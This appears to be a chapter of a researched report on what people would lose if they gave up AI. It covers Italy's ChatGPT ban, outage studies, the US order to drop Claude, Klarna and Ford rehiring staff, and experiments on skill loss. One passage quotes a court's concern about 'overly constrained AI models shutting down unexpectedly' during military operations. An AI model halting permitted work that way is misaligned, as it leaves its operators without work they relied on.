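Tao (2026) argues that mathematicians are solving good open problems faster than they can replace them. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but people would learn nothing from solving most of these. If Tao is right, mathematicians who took over from AI would have fewer good problems on which to learn their trade, and a society that gave AI up earlier would have kept more of them.

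### Work that experts still do better

OpenAI's model made no publishable progress on more than 90% of the 4,000 problems it attempted. People had not solved those problems either, so this doesn't show that experts are better at them. People's clearest advantages are in work whose quality is hard to check. For example, Moshkovitz could not follow an AI proof that a computer had checked, partly because its citations were often irrelevant, whereas a good mathematician would have explained the idea.

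A plausible reason for this pattern is that developers can train and test models well on theorems, because a proof checker can mark millions of attempts, whereas nothing can mark a business strategy or a research plan so quickly. Williams suggests that the skills behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

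The poor results of AI agents on freelance projects and on the tasks of Epoch AI's staff fit this pattern. Research ideas are another example, though the evidence is older. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from either an expert or a language model. In an earlier study, reviewers who saw only the written proposals had judged the model's ideas more original. After the researchers carried out the ideas, reviewers' scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the experts', and the experts' ideas scored higher on several measures. Today's models are far stronger and might do better, but the study shows that judging an idea before anyone has tried it can be very misleading.

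In medicine, a trial of AI working alongside experts measures more directly what people would lose without it. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. For the other half, AI software rated each scan's risk, and in most cases only one radiologist then read it. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, although some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Without the software, screening would continue, but radiologists would have to do 79 per cent more readings and would find about a fifth fewer cancers.

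## What happened when AI was switched off

The Swedish trial compared radiologists working with and without AI, but few people have had to give up an AI system they already relied on. In the known cases, people stopped because a regulator banned a chatbot, data centres failed, a president ordered agencies to drop a supplier, or researchers paid volunteers to do so. Most work carried on each time, but most of the people affected could switch to another AI system, and many expected to get theirs back soon.

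### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

In March 2023 a security flaw let some ChatGPT users see other people's conversations and personal details. Shortly afterwards Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and on 31 March the company blocked access from the country. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting users object to the use of their data for training.

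Italy's ban on ChatGPT was a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that let them compare people affected with similar people who were not. It was a fairly good one because the regulator acted over privacy and gave no public warning. If the regulator had banned ChatGPT because Italian firms were struggling with it, those struggles could have caused any later decline.

Researchers cannot simply compare Italy before and after the ban, since work also slows down for other reasons, such as the approach of Easter. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in similar countries from the change in Italy:

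effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

Suppose Italian programmers made 100 changes to their code each day before the ban and 90 during it, while French programmers went from 100 to 96. Italian output fell by 10, but 4 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 6. The method assumes that, without the ban, Italian output would have changed by as much as French output did. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that natural experiments are more realistic than laboratory experiments but give researchers less control.

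### Three answers about programmers

Programmers are easy to study because GitHub, a website where they store and share code, records the time of every change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) is a revision of a paper first released in April 2023. The first version covered about 8,000 professional programmers and found that output in Italy fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time, and Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that looking for a way round the ban had itself disrupted people's work.

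The 2024 version, with more than 36,000 users, did not confirm that collapse. It compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain over the last four working days before the ban and the first four after it, before Easter. Experienced programmers' overall output showed no systematic change, although they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. In the first two working days without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on a given day, and the quality of their work rose.

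ChatGPT's mistakes could explain this. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. Beginners who lost access to ChatGPT no longer had to find and fix its bad code.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over a much longer period and found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent, and less experienced programmers lost the most. Programmers also took up new languages 8.4 per cent less often. When ChatGPT came back, they reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6 per cent more.

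The length of the window probably explains much of the disagreement. A programmer may spend days on work before sharing it, so code that appeared in the first four days of the ban may have been nearly finished when the ban began. A short disruption also looks smaller when averaged over a longer period. If output had halved for two days and then recovered completely, the average loss over twenty working days would have been 5 per cent, not far from 6.4.

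The studies also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a programmer did any work of a given kind each day, so someone who made one change instead of three would look just as productive. Bonabi and colleagues combined new projects, changes to code and proposals to merge code into a shared project. Neither measure reflects the quality of the software, though Kreitmeir and Raschky also checked how many proposed changes project owners accepted.

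The longer study is more useful for judging whether a society could give up AI, because that society would be without it for more than four days. The 6.4 per cent loss is an average over all the Italian programmers in the study, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If only a third had used it and the others were unaffected, the users would have lost about 19 per cent.

If Italians evaded the ban, both studies would underestimate its effect. They could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, and online guides explained how. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it was unlikely to have changed their results much. Programmers could also legally keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology. The studies therefore measured the effect of losing one popular AI tool while others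 remained available.

### A month's ban and a 9 per cent fall

Public companies may have found the ban harder to evade, because many restrict what employees can install on their networks. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much investors thought the ban would cost such companies. It ranked industries by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or speed up. Shares in the most exposed Italian industries did 1.5 per cent worse than those in the least exposed over the first three days, and about 5.5 per cent worse over the whole ban. Compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe, the more exposed Italian companies lost around 9 per cent of their value.

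The 9 per cent loss is far too large to be explained by four weeks without ChatGPT alone. If a company is worth fifteen years of its profits, losing all its profit for a month would reduce its value by only about 0.6 per cent. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI again. Bertomeu and colleagues think this possible because exposed companies' shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned. If so, most of the 9 per cent reflects investors' guesses about the cost of future restrictions. Something else may have hurt these companies at the same time, although the comparison with the rest of Europe makes that less likely.

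Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole. Smaller and younger companies suffered most, and the ban may have protected some larger ones from competition. A restriction on AI can therefore be expensive for particular firms but much less so for the country.

Their evidence on financial analysts is more informative about work. During the ban, analysts in Italy could still make forecasts without ChatGPT, but they issued fewer than analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies. Because both groups covered the same companies, news about those companies can't explain the difference.

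### Why the ban says little about 2026

Italy lost access to ChatGPT four months after its release. In that time, hardly any company could have dismissed its translators, rebuilt its software around ChatGPT or trained a new employee to work with it, and people who had done their jobs without AI the previous autumn still knew how to.

The tools were also much weaker. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub programmers whose use of AI they could observe. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of changes programmers made by 40 per cent. Adding interactive coding agents brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent. A programmer who had gained the full 180 per cent and then stopped using AI would make 64 per cent fewer changes, ten times the loss that Bonabi and colleagues measured in Italy.

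The amount of finished software would fall much less. Demirer and colleagues found that the same tools raised the number of releases, or versions published for others to use, by only 30 per cent. They think human work on other steps limited the increase. Losing the tools would then reduce releases by about 23 per cent, provided programmers worked as well as they did before they had them. That would be a serious loss for a software company, similar to a shortage of programmers, but programming would continue.

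Italians also expected ChatGPT to return. OpenAI was negotiating with the regulator within days, and the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, publicly hoped that people could use ChatGPT again as soon as possible. A company that expects its software back in a few weeks will put off some work and do the rest more slowly, but it won't hire anyone. The ban therefore shows how people coped with a temporary loss, while a permanent withdrawal would force them to replace what they had lost and give them time to do it.

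### A few hours without ChatGPT

Unplanned outages have the same limitation, but there have been many more of them, and they come without warning. Most research on them is about the stock market, where researchers can see what people do minute by minute.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined eight major ChatGPT outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted about two hours on average, and trading volume fell significantly. Chong's article *Generative AI and the stock market*, published by the researchers' university, SMU, puts the fall at roughly 10 per cent of average volume, while another SMU page puts it at about 6 per cent.

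Trading slowed about half an hour into an outage, and the decline was larger for companies that had just released news. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of the news rather than to place their orders. Without it, some of them presumably read more slowly or waited.

Chong compares this with power cuts. Earlier research found that share trading fell by 3 to 7 per cent on the first full day of a cut that affected 0.5 per cent of American electricity customers. The comparison does not show that ChatGPT is as important to investors as electricity, because the ChatGPT outages affected users everywhere and the power cuts affected only a small share of customers.

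Private investors also traded 5.6 per cent less during ChatGPT outages, according to *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026), which compared trading in 2,340 American stocks during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times on the previous five trading days. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (WashU Olin, 2025) reports that private investors' trades usually moved in line with a measure of sentiment derived from AI, but stopped doing so during outages.

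Less trading is not necessarily a loss. During outages, He found, prices swung about 9 per cent less, trading became slightly cheaper, and investors disagreed more. According to He, this is because ChatGPT gives many people similar answers, so they buy, sell and overreact together. If so, some of ChatGPT's effect on trading was harmful, and no one would need to pay people to replace that part.

Other evidence suggests that markets worked less well without ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports signs that share prices took longer to reflect new information during outages. In Italy, Bertomeu and colleagues found that the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell a share widened during the ban, whereas a study by He found that it narrowed during American outages. Italian investors lost ChatGPT for a month and had fewer forecasts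 to rely on, which may explain the difference. Markets clearly work without ChatGPT, though it is still unclear whether they work better with it.

A two-hour outage is a poor guide to what would be lost if AI were withdrawn permanently, because the easiest way to deal with a short outage is often to wait. A client may lose almost nothing if an analyst's report arrives two hours late, but loses the report's full value if the analyst can never write it.

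### The morning three chatbots failed

A company that loses one AI system can often switch to another. That became much harder on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at once. Walker (2026) noted that day in *Widespread AI outage underway* that single outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail together.

Claude and Grok began to fail at about 9.30 a.m. US Eastern time, and OpenAI reported problems with ChatGPT at 10.43. Grok was out for more than three and a half hours. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' records and found that the three disruptions overlapped for 93 minutes. The disruptions also affected the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, so programmers could not avoid them by leaving the chat window. Some users reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Schoon (2026),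 in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, reports that Google never announced an outage.

The failures may have had a common cause. SpaceXAI blamed its Memphis data centre and apologised to other companies that use its computing power. It did not name them, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic had signed a deal earlier in the year to lease computing power from SpaceXAI. Anthropic attributed Claude's problems only to its infrastructure, while OpenAI blamed a routing error. None of the companies has linked the three failures, and Ticong warns that their timing alone does not show a common cause.

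Nobody appears to have measured how much work stopped. The reports from that morning rely on the companies' incident records and user complaints, which show that people noticed the outage but not how much it disrupted them. The outage would be an obvious subject for the method that He used, because it happened in the middle of an American working morning and there were far more users than in 2023.

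The outage shows that a business can't always replace one AI supplier with another. AI companies that rent the same data centres can fail together, so having several suppliers may protect a business less than it seems to.

Switching also takes preparation. Ticong notes that software tied to one company's model will not work with another unless engineers have set it up to, and that a second model may lack the permissions or background information it needs. She suggests that companies rehearse by temporarily removing their main model from a piece of work. Running the same drill with every model removed would show them which tasks their staff can still do, and how long each takes, before the next failure.

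Customers had more choice in June 2026, when only one company's newest models became unavailable. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the American government restricted their export on national security grounds. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the restrictions ended weeks later, around the start of July. Customers presumably used older models or a competitor's in the meantime, so the suspension was closer to a short return to the AI of a few months earlier than to life without AI.

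### How American agencies gave up Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, most agencies had to stop at once, but the Pentagon had six months because Claude was already embedded in military systems.

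Civilian agencies had been using Claude for ordinary office work. FedScoop reports that the Department of Commerce used it to write analytical reports and make charts, and that a national laboratory in Idaho was testing it for coding. Civil servants did all this work before Claude existed, so the order could have been a good test of whether people can resume work they had handed to AI.

Agencies mostly gave the work to other AI systems. The State Department switched its internal chatbot, StateChat, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so staff still had a chatbot, though it may have been worse for a while. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls GPT-4.1 outdated and lists the Treasury, the health department and the housing department among the other agencies that were dropping Anthropic's products. Republic World's *After Pentagon, More Agencies Switch to OpenAI* adds the Federal Housing Finance Agency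 and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which announced that they were ending all use of Claude.

The Pentagon had more trouble replacing Claude. Until shortly before the order, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). One official recalled a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on a single supplier. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a report by Reuters, gives the example of Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. Palantir had built parts of Maven with Claude's coding tool and would have to rebuild them. A contractor who had helped the military adopt chatbots estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

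Some work went back to people. An official told Reuters that staff were searching large sets of data by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel, instead of asking Claude as they had previously. Developers also faced losing the AI agents they had built to sift through data. The official called the change wasteful, but nobody reported that the searches had stopped.

This is limited evidence for the four-step argument. Reuters spoke mostly to people who liked Claude and wanted to keep it, including some contractors who install such systems for a living. Those interviewed described frustration and delay but gave no figures for how much longer a search took in Excel, or how many searches people no longer bothered to make. Those figures would show whether the Pentagon had kept this function or only a small part of it.

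Many of the people told to stop using Claude were slow to do so. Some Pentagon staff delayed because they were still using it to automate their work, and one agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. As in Italy, people who expected the ban to end had little reason to build replacements for what they had lost.

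Going slowly turned out to be a reasonable choice for civilian agencies. On 27 August a federal judge blocked the wider measures against Anthropic, although *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. By September agencies could buy Claude for $1 a user, and *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that the offer would run until the end of October.

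An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own ban on Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A military that had kept people able to do the same work would have less to fear from such a shutdown, whoever supplied the model.

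### Ten people without any language model

Programmers in Italy could still use Copilot, and American agencies could still use OpenAI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had no language model at all. The researchers asked heavy users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days and to write in a diary whenever they wanted to use one, then interviewed them afterwards. The paper analyses the experiences of ten people: six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. Eight of the ten normally used language models more than ten times a day.

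For much of their work, the volunteers went back to searching the web, reading sources themselves and writing their own text. Searching felt surprisingly hard because they had to think of keywords and try several, whereas they were used to asking a question once. Some asked other people for help and worried about being a nuisance, but two of them found people more helpful than the models.

They also did some work less well. A graduate student who usually had ChatGPT correct emails to a professor decided that the English didn't have to be perfect. They put off or dropped other tasks. One student gave up organising information, and another saved up work for when the study was over. The DJ began looking up equipment but decided it wasn't worth the time. The English teacher found that preparing materials took much longer than expected, and had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime.

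These are the same three losses as in the translation example: less work, worse work and slower work. Some of what the volunteers gave up, such as perfect English in an email, was probably worth little to them, like the contracts that weren't worth translating at $1,000 each. Having to choose also made some volunteers think harder about which parts of their work mattered most, and several felt the results were more their own.

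Ten people, most of them students in their twenties, can't show how common these experiences are. In their study, Oh and colleagues chose them because they depended on language models, so typical workers would probably have had an easier time. The volunteers also had to keep up with coworkers and classmates who still had AI, and some felt at a disadvantage. If everyone gave up AI together, that pressure would disappear, and a professor might again expect an essay to take a week.

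In four days without AI, no one had time to relearn a skill or hire help, but participants could postpone their hardest work. The junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug" after long reliance on AI. One student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could.

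## Companies that gave work back to people

A company that is unhappy with its AI can choose which work to give back to people and can take months to hire them, unlike users who lose AI to a ban or an outage. The two best-known companies that did this are Klarna, a Swedish firm that lets shoppers pay later, and the carmaker Ford. Both turned to people because AI was doing part of the work badly, and both kept using AI for the rest.

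### Klarna's customer service

Klarna froze hiring in 2023 and let its workforce shrink as people left. Gizmodo reports that Klarna's customer service chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's technology, handled two-thirds of conversations within a month of its launch. Klarna said in 2024 that the chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to the blog thom.eu, the company also claimed that the chatbot resolved problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, that 25 per cent fewer customers had to ask again, and that customers were as satisfied as with human agents. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to that year's profit.

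In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

Klarna both claimed equal customer satisfaction and admitted lower quality, and both could be true. If 95 customers in 100 ask simple questions and get good answers, bad answers to the other five, who have disputed payments or suspect fraud, will hardly change the average satisfaction score.

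Klarna recruited far fewer people than the publicity suggested. It started with a pilot in which remote workers would take shifts in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup". Newswav's *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers* reports that only two had begun work, and that Klarna hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it used through outside companies. Much of the plan was therefore to replace one group of people with another. Elsewhere, Klarna still did not replace employees who left.

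If Klarna had 2,000 outside agents while the chatbot did the work of 700, the chatbot did only about a quarter of the work. That would be less than its share of conversations, presumably because people handled the longer and harder cases.

Klarna has since given the chatbot more to do. *Building an Agentic Enterprise*, an online guide to using AI agents, cites figures from the company's earnings call in November 2025. By then the chatbot was doing the work of 853 human agents and saving about $60 million a year, and Klarna had fewer than 3,000 employees, down from about 5,500. A year later, a spokesperson said Klarna needed people for "complex, sensitive cases" and had directly hired a "small number" of them (Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*).

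Klarna could probably afford to give all this work back to people, since $60 million is about 2 per cent of its 2024 revenue of $2.8 billion. It would have to find 853 agents who together speak more than 35 languages, and some customers might again wait 11 minutes for an answer. But it has no commercial reason to do so while the chatbot handles routine questions well enough.

### Ford's veteran engineers

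In June 2026 Ford told reporters that it had turned to about 350 veteran engineers, known inside the company as "gray beards", after its automated quality systems fell short of its expectations. Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality car.

Ford hired the 350 engineers over three years, according to *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, a Bloomberg report in TTNews based on the executives' call with journalists. Many were former employees, and others came from suppliers. This account is probably the most reliable. Ford's press release, Ford (2026), also describes the hiring as part of a change that took several years, but gives the number as roughly 300. Promotions may explain the difference, because some reports count engineers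 whom Ford promoted. Some reports also give the impression that Ford rehired all 350 at once. Hong dates the hiring to June, and the headline of The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) implies that all of them had worked there before.

It is also unclear how many of the former employees had lost their jobs to AI. Ford has cut about 5,300 salaried positions since 2020, but The Next Web notes that Poon was vague about why the experienced engineers had left. Some may have retired.

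Ford has not listed the defects that its automated systems missed. CBT News reported that Ford had installed 900 AI-assisted cameras to catch quality problems, but that the cameras could not replace experienced technicians and the automated systems were unreliable when Ford gave them incomplete data. Poon said that engineers had left before anyone used their knowledge to train the AI.

The veterans mainly look for flaws in designs before production, rather than inspect finished parts. A camera can detect a loose hose, but an engineer who has worked on several generations of cars may notice that a properly fitted hose runs too close to a hot part and will crack in five years. The veterans hold compulsory weekly design reviews, train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools.

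Ford uses more AI than before. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 cameras check hoses, electrical connections and other parts in 33 plants. Ford has also added more than 100,000 AI-powered tests of its software.

Ford's cars have improved a great deal. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the market research firm JD Power's 2026 survey of problems in the first 90 days of ownership. Owners reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 (about 21 per cent) fewer than a year earlier.

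The veterans probably contributed to this, but nobody can say how much. Ford also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply and manufacturing, involved suppliers earlier and tested its software more thoroughly. Its largest improvement was in infotainment, the screens and software that control music and navigation, where reviews of mechanical designs would have helped least. New cars also improved across the whole industry that year (JD Power, 2026).

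Ford reports that its warranty costs fell in 2025 and expects them to fall again in 2026. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said the company was saving hundreds of millions of dollars on warranties and recalls. In October 2026 an analyst at Morningstar agreed that Ford was controlling its warranty costs well (Whiston (2026), in *Ford Earnings*).

Recalls have been slower to improve. In 2025 Ford nearly doubled the previous record of 77 recalls by one carmaker in a year, according to The Detroit News. By late June 2026 it had issued another 51, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, expects fewer recalls as newer vehicles replace older ones, but could not give a date. If he is right, a company that brings back its experts can still face years of recall costs from mistakes made without them.

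### How often companies hire people back

Nobody keeps an official count of such reversals. Bussewitz (2026) notes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…* that their frequency is hard to know, partly because companies don't always announce them. Most available figures come from surveys by businesses that sell services to employers.

In October 2026 SHL, which sells tests for assessing job applicants and employees, published its own survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. SHL asked them whether an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. Across both countries 16 per cent said yes, and among the American respondents 19.1 per cent did.

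In its headline for Hong's article, Fortune changed this to "nearly 20%" of the American workers whom AI had replaced, which is a very different claim. Suppose AI replaced 10 people in a workforce of 1,000, and their employers asked two of them back. The share would be 20 per cent by the headline's measure and 0.2 per cent by SHL's.

SHL's figure is hard to believe if it describes American workers in general. The United States has about 160 million workers, so 19.1 per cent would be about 31 million people. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoff announcements, counted 54,836 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and another 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026. 31 million is more than 170 times the total of about 176,000. Challenger misses job cuts that companies make quietly or attribute to something else, but it is unlikely to miss that many.

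Some of SHL's respondents may have counted losing a task, or moving to another team, as being replaced. Others may have answered carelessly, and the sample may not have been representative. SHL surveyed only people with jobs, so it left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still unemployed. SHL also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells assessments of what workers can do. One of its executives said that reversals happen when companies automate a role before properly assessing what the person in it can do.

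The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed hiring managers instead of workers. In its July 2026 survey, 32 per cent of those whose organisations had cut positions because of AI said they later had to reinstate the same or similar ones. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 29 per cent, from an earlier Robert Half survey of 2,000 hiring managers. These surveys use a more sensible denominator than SHL's, but they count organisations rather than jobs, so a company that cut 200 positions and restored three would count as much as one that restored all 200. Robert Half also has a reason to publicise the trend, because it earns money when companies hire.

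About 40 per cent of the managers who had reinstated roles said that the work needed knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, and 38 per cent said that it needed more human checking than they had expected. But 39 per cent mentioned growing demand, and a growing company can hire more people even if its AI works perfectly.

Careerminds, which employers pay to help their laid-off staff find new jobs, conducted a survey on rehiring in February 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, the survey found that 32.7 per cent of companies that had made layoffs because of AI had since refilled between 25 and 50 per cent of the jobs they had cut.

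The research firm Forrester predicted in late 2025 that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they had attributed to AI, and that most companies would use the opportunity to hire cheaper workers abroad. If this is right, much of the work would return to people in other countries rather than to the employees who used to do it.

### Replacements that have lasted

Most companies have not reversed their cuts. In Robert Half's July survey, 32 per cent of organisations had reinstated some positions, while about two-thirds had not. Employers also attributed more than twice as many job cuts to AI in the first ten months of 2026 as in all of 2025, which would be unlikely if most earlier replacements had failed.

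Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger were among the companies that had announced AI-related job cuts by late October. Bussewitz reports no reversals at any of the three, but it is too early to expect any, since Ford took three years to hire its veterans. Some companies cut jobs to free up money for AI rather than because AI can do the work. If such a company gave up AI, it could use the money to restore the jobs, and people would return to tasks that AI had never taken over.

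Klarna's chatbot is better evidence of a lasting replacement, because the company examined the chatbot's weaknesses, hired people for difficult cases and still gave it more work. Replacement may be less likely to last where customers dislike dealing with a machine. SHRM (2026), a report by an American association of human resources professionals, estimates that 20 per cent of American jobs are already at least half automated, but that only 5.1 per cent of American jobs are both at least half automated and free of non-technical barriers to replacing the worker. The most common of these barriers is client preference.

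In many companies AI has not replaced anyone, so existing staff could take the work back. In October 2025 the research firm Gartner surveyed 321 customer service managers and found that only 20 per cent had reduced their staff as they adopted AI. The other 80 per cent could go back to working without AI fairly easily, unless their staff were already using it to serve many more customers.

### Why one company's return is easier than everyone's

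Ford shows that a company can successfully return an important function to people while experienced workers are still available and affordable. This supports the four-step argument, but mainly for work that AI was doing badly. Replacing an error-prone AI with people may even save money, as Ford seems to have done on warranty costs. A company has much less reason to hire people when AI does the work well, so news reports of reversals include few examples of the work that would be most expensive to take back.

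Klarna and Ford both kept using AI. Klarna had people handle complicated complaints while the chatbot answered routine questions, and Ford had people review designs while cameras inspected hoses. A society that gave up AI would also need people to answer the routine questions and inspect the hoses. Pentagon staff came closer to giving up AI that worked when they searched data in Excel instead of asking Claude, but they did so only because the president had ordered it.

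Ford also benefited from hiring when its competitors were not looking for hundreds of the same people. Its 350 veterans are about 0.2 per cent of its 169,000 employees. If 1,000 such engineers were retired or between jobs and willing to return, one carmaker could easily hire 350, but ten carmakers that each needed 350 would be 2,500 short.

Workers who know they are hard to replace can also ask for more. In SHL's survey, 51 per cent of returning workers wanted a substantial pay rise before coming back, and 42 per cent wanted written guarantees of job security. Those percentages may be no more reliable than SHL's others, but people whose employer had dismissed them once would probably not come back on their old terms. Higher pay might bring some veterans out of retirement for a few years, but after that companies would depend on the younger people they had trained.

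## Whether people keep the skills to take the work back

Ford's veterans could go back to reviewing designs because they had learned the job before the company tried to automate it. If a society gave up AI after twenty years of heavy use, it might have few people like them. Experienced workers could lose skills they stopped using, and beginners who had always had AI might never learn them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that it is harder to detect skills people never learned than skills they lost. Data on AI use mostly show how people apply skills they already have, while experiments on learning are too small to cover an economy. The paper does not claim that AI has already eroded learning on a large scale.

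### Working without AI straight after using it

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. About half, chosen at random, had a GPT-5 assistant for most of a set of problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The others worked without AI throughout. The assistant already had the solution to each fraction problem, so participants only had to type "answer?" to get it.

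| Task | People analysed | Solved unaided, after AI | Solved unaided, never had AI | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between people. By convention, a gap of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

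The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The second experiment used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

People who had used AI also gave up more often. In the first experiment, they skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, while the others skipped 11 per cent. In the reading experiment, the figures were 8 per cent and 1 per cent. In the second experiment, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

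How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task to begin with.

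Each experiment took about 15 minutes, and the unaided problems came immediately after the assisted ones. That is too little time to forget how to add fractions, so the participants had more likely missed some practice or lost patience. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasted even a few hours. The participants' pay also did not depend on correct answers, whereas in most jobs it would.

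To study how AI affects learning, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could get help from an assistant running GPT-4o. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, that half scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations and about 15 per cent of the marks (the paper gives 17 per cent). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

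The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average. Four people who left all the coding to AI took 19.5 minutes and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, and two who had AI write the code and then asked it questions about the code scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, but the comparison suggests that people can use AI and still learn if they try to understand the result. The quiz was part of the same session, so it measured what people had failed to learn in about half an hour, and they might have caught up after a month of using the library.

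Other evidence is more encouraging. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, had 1,174 adults in Argentina diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it, some of them with AI. On follow-up questions answered without AI, those who had used it did no worse than those who had not, and the less educated among them did slightly better. Participants earned more for better answers, which may have kept them trying. However, the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so the answers showed what people had understood, not whether they could solve another problem.

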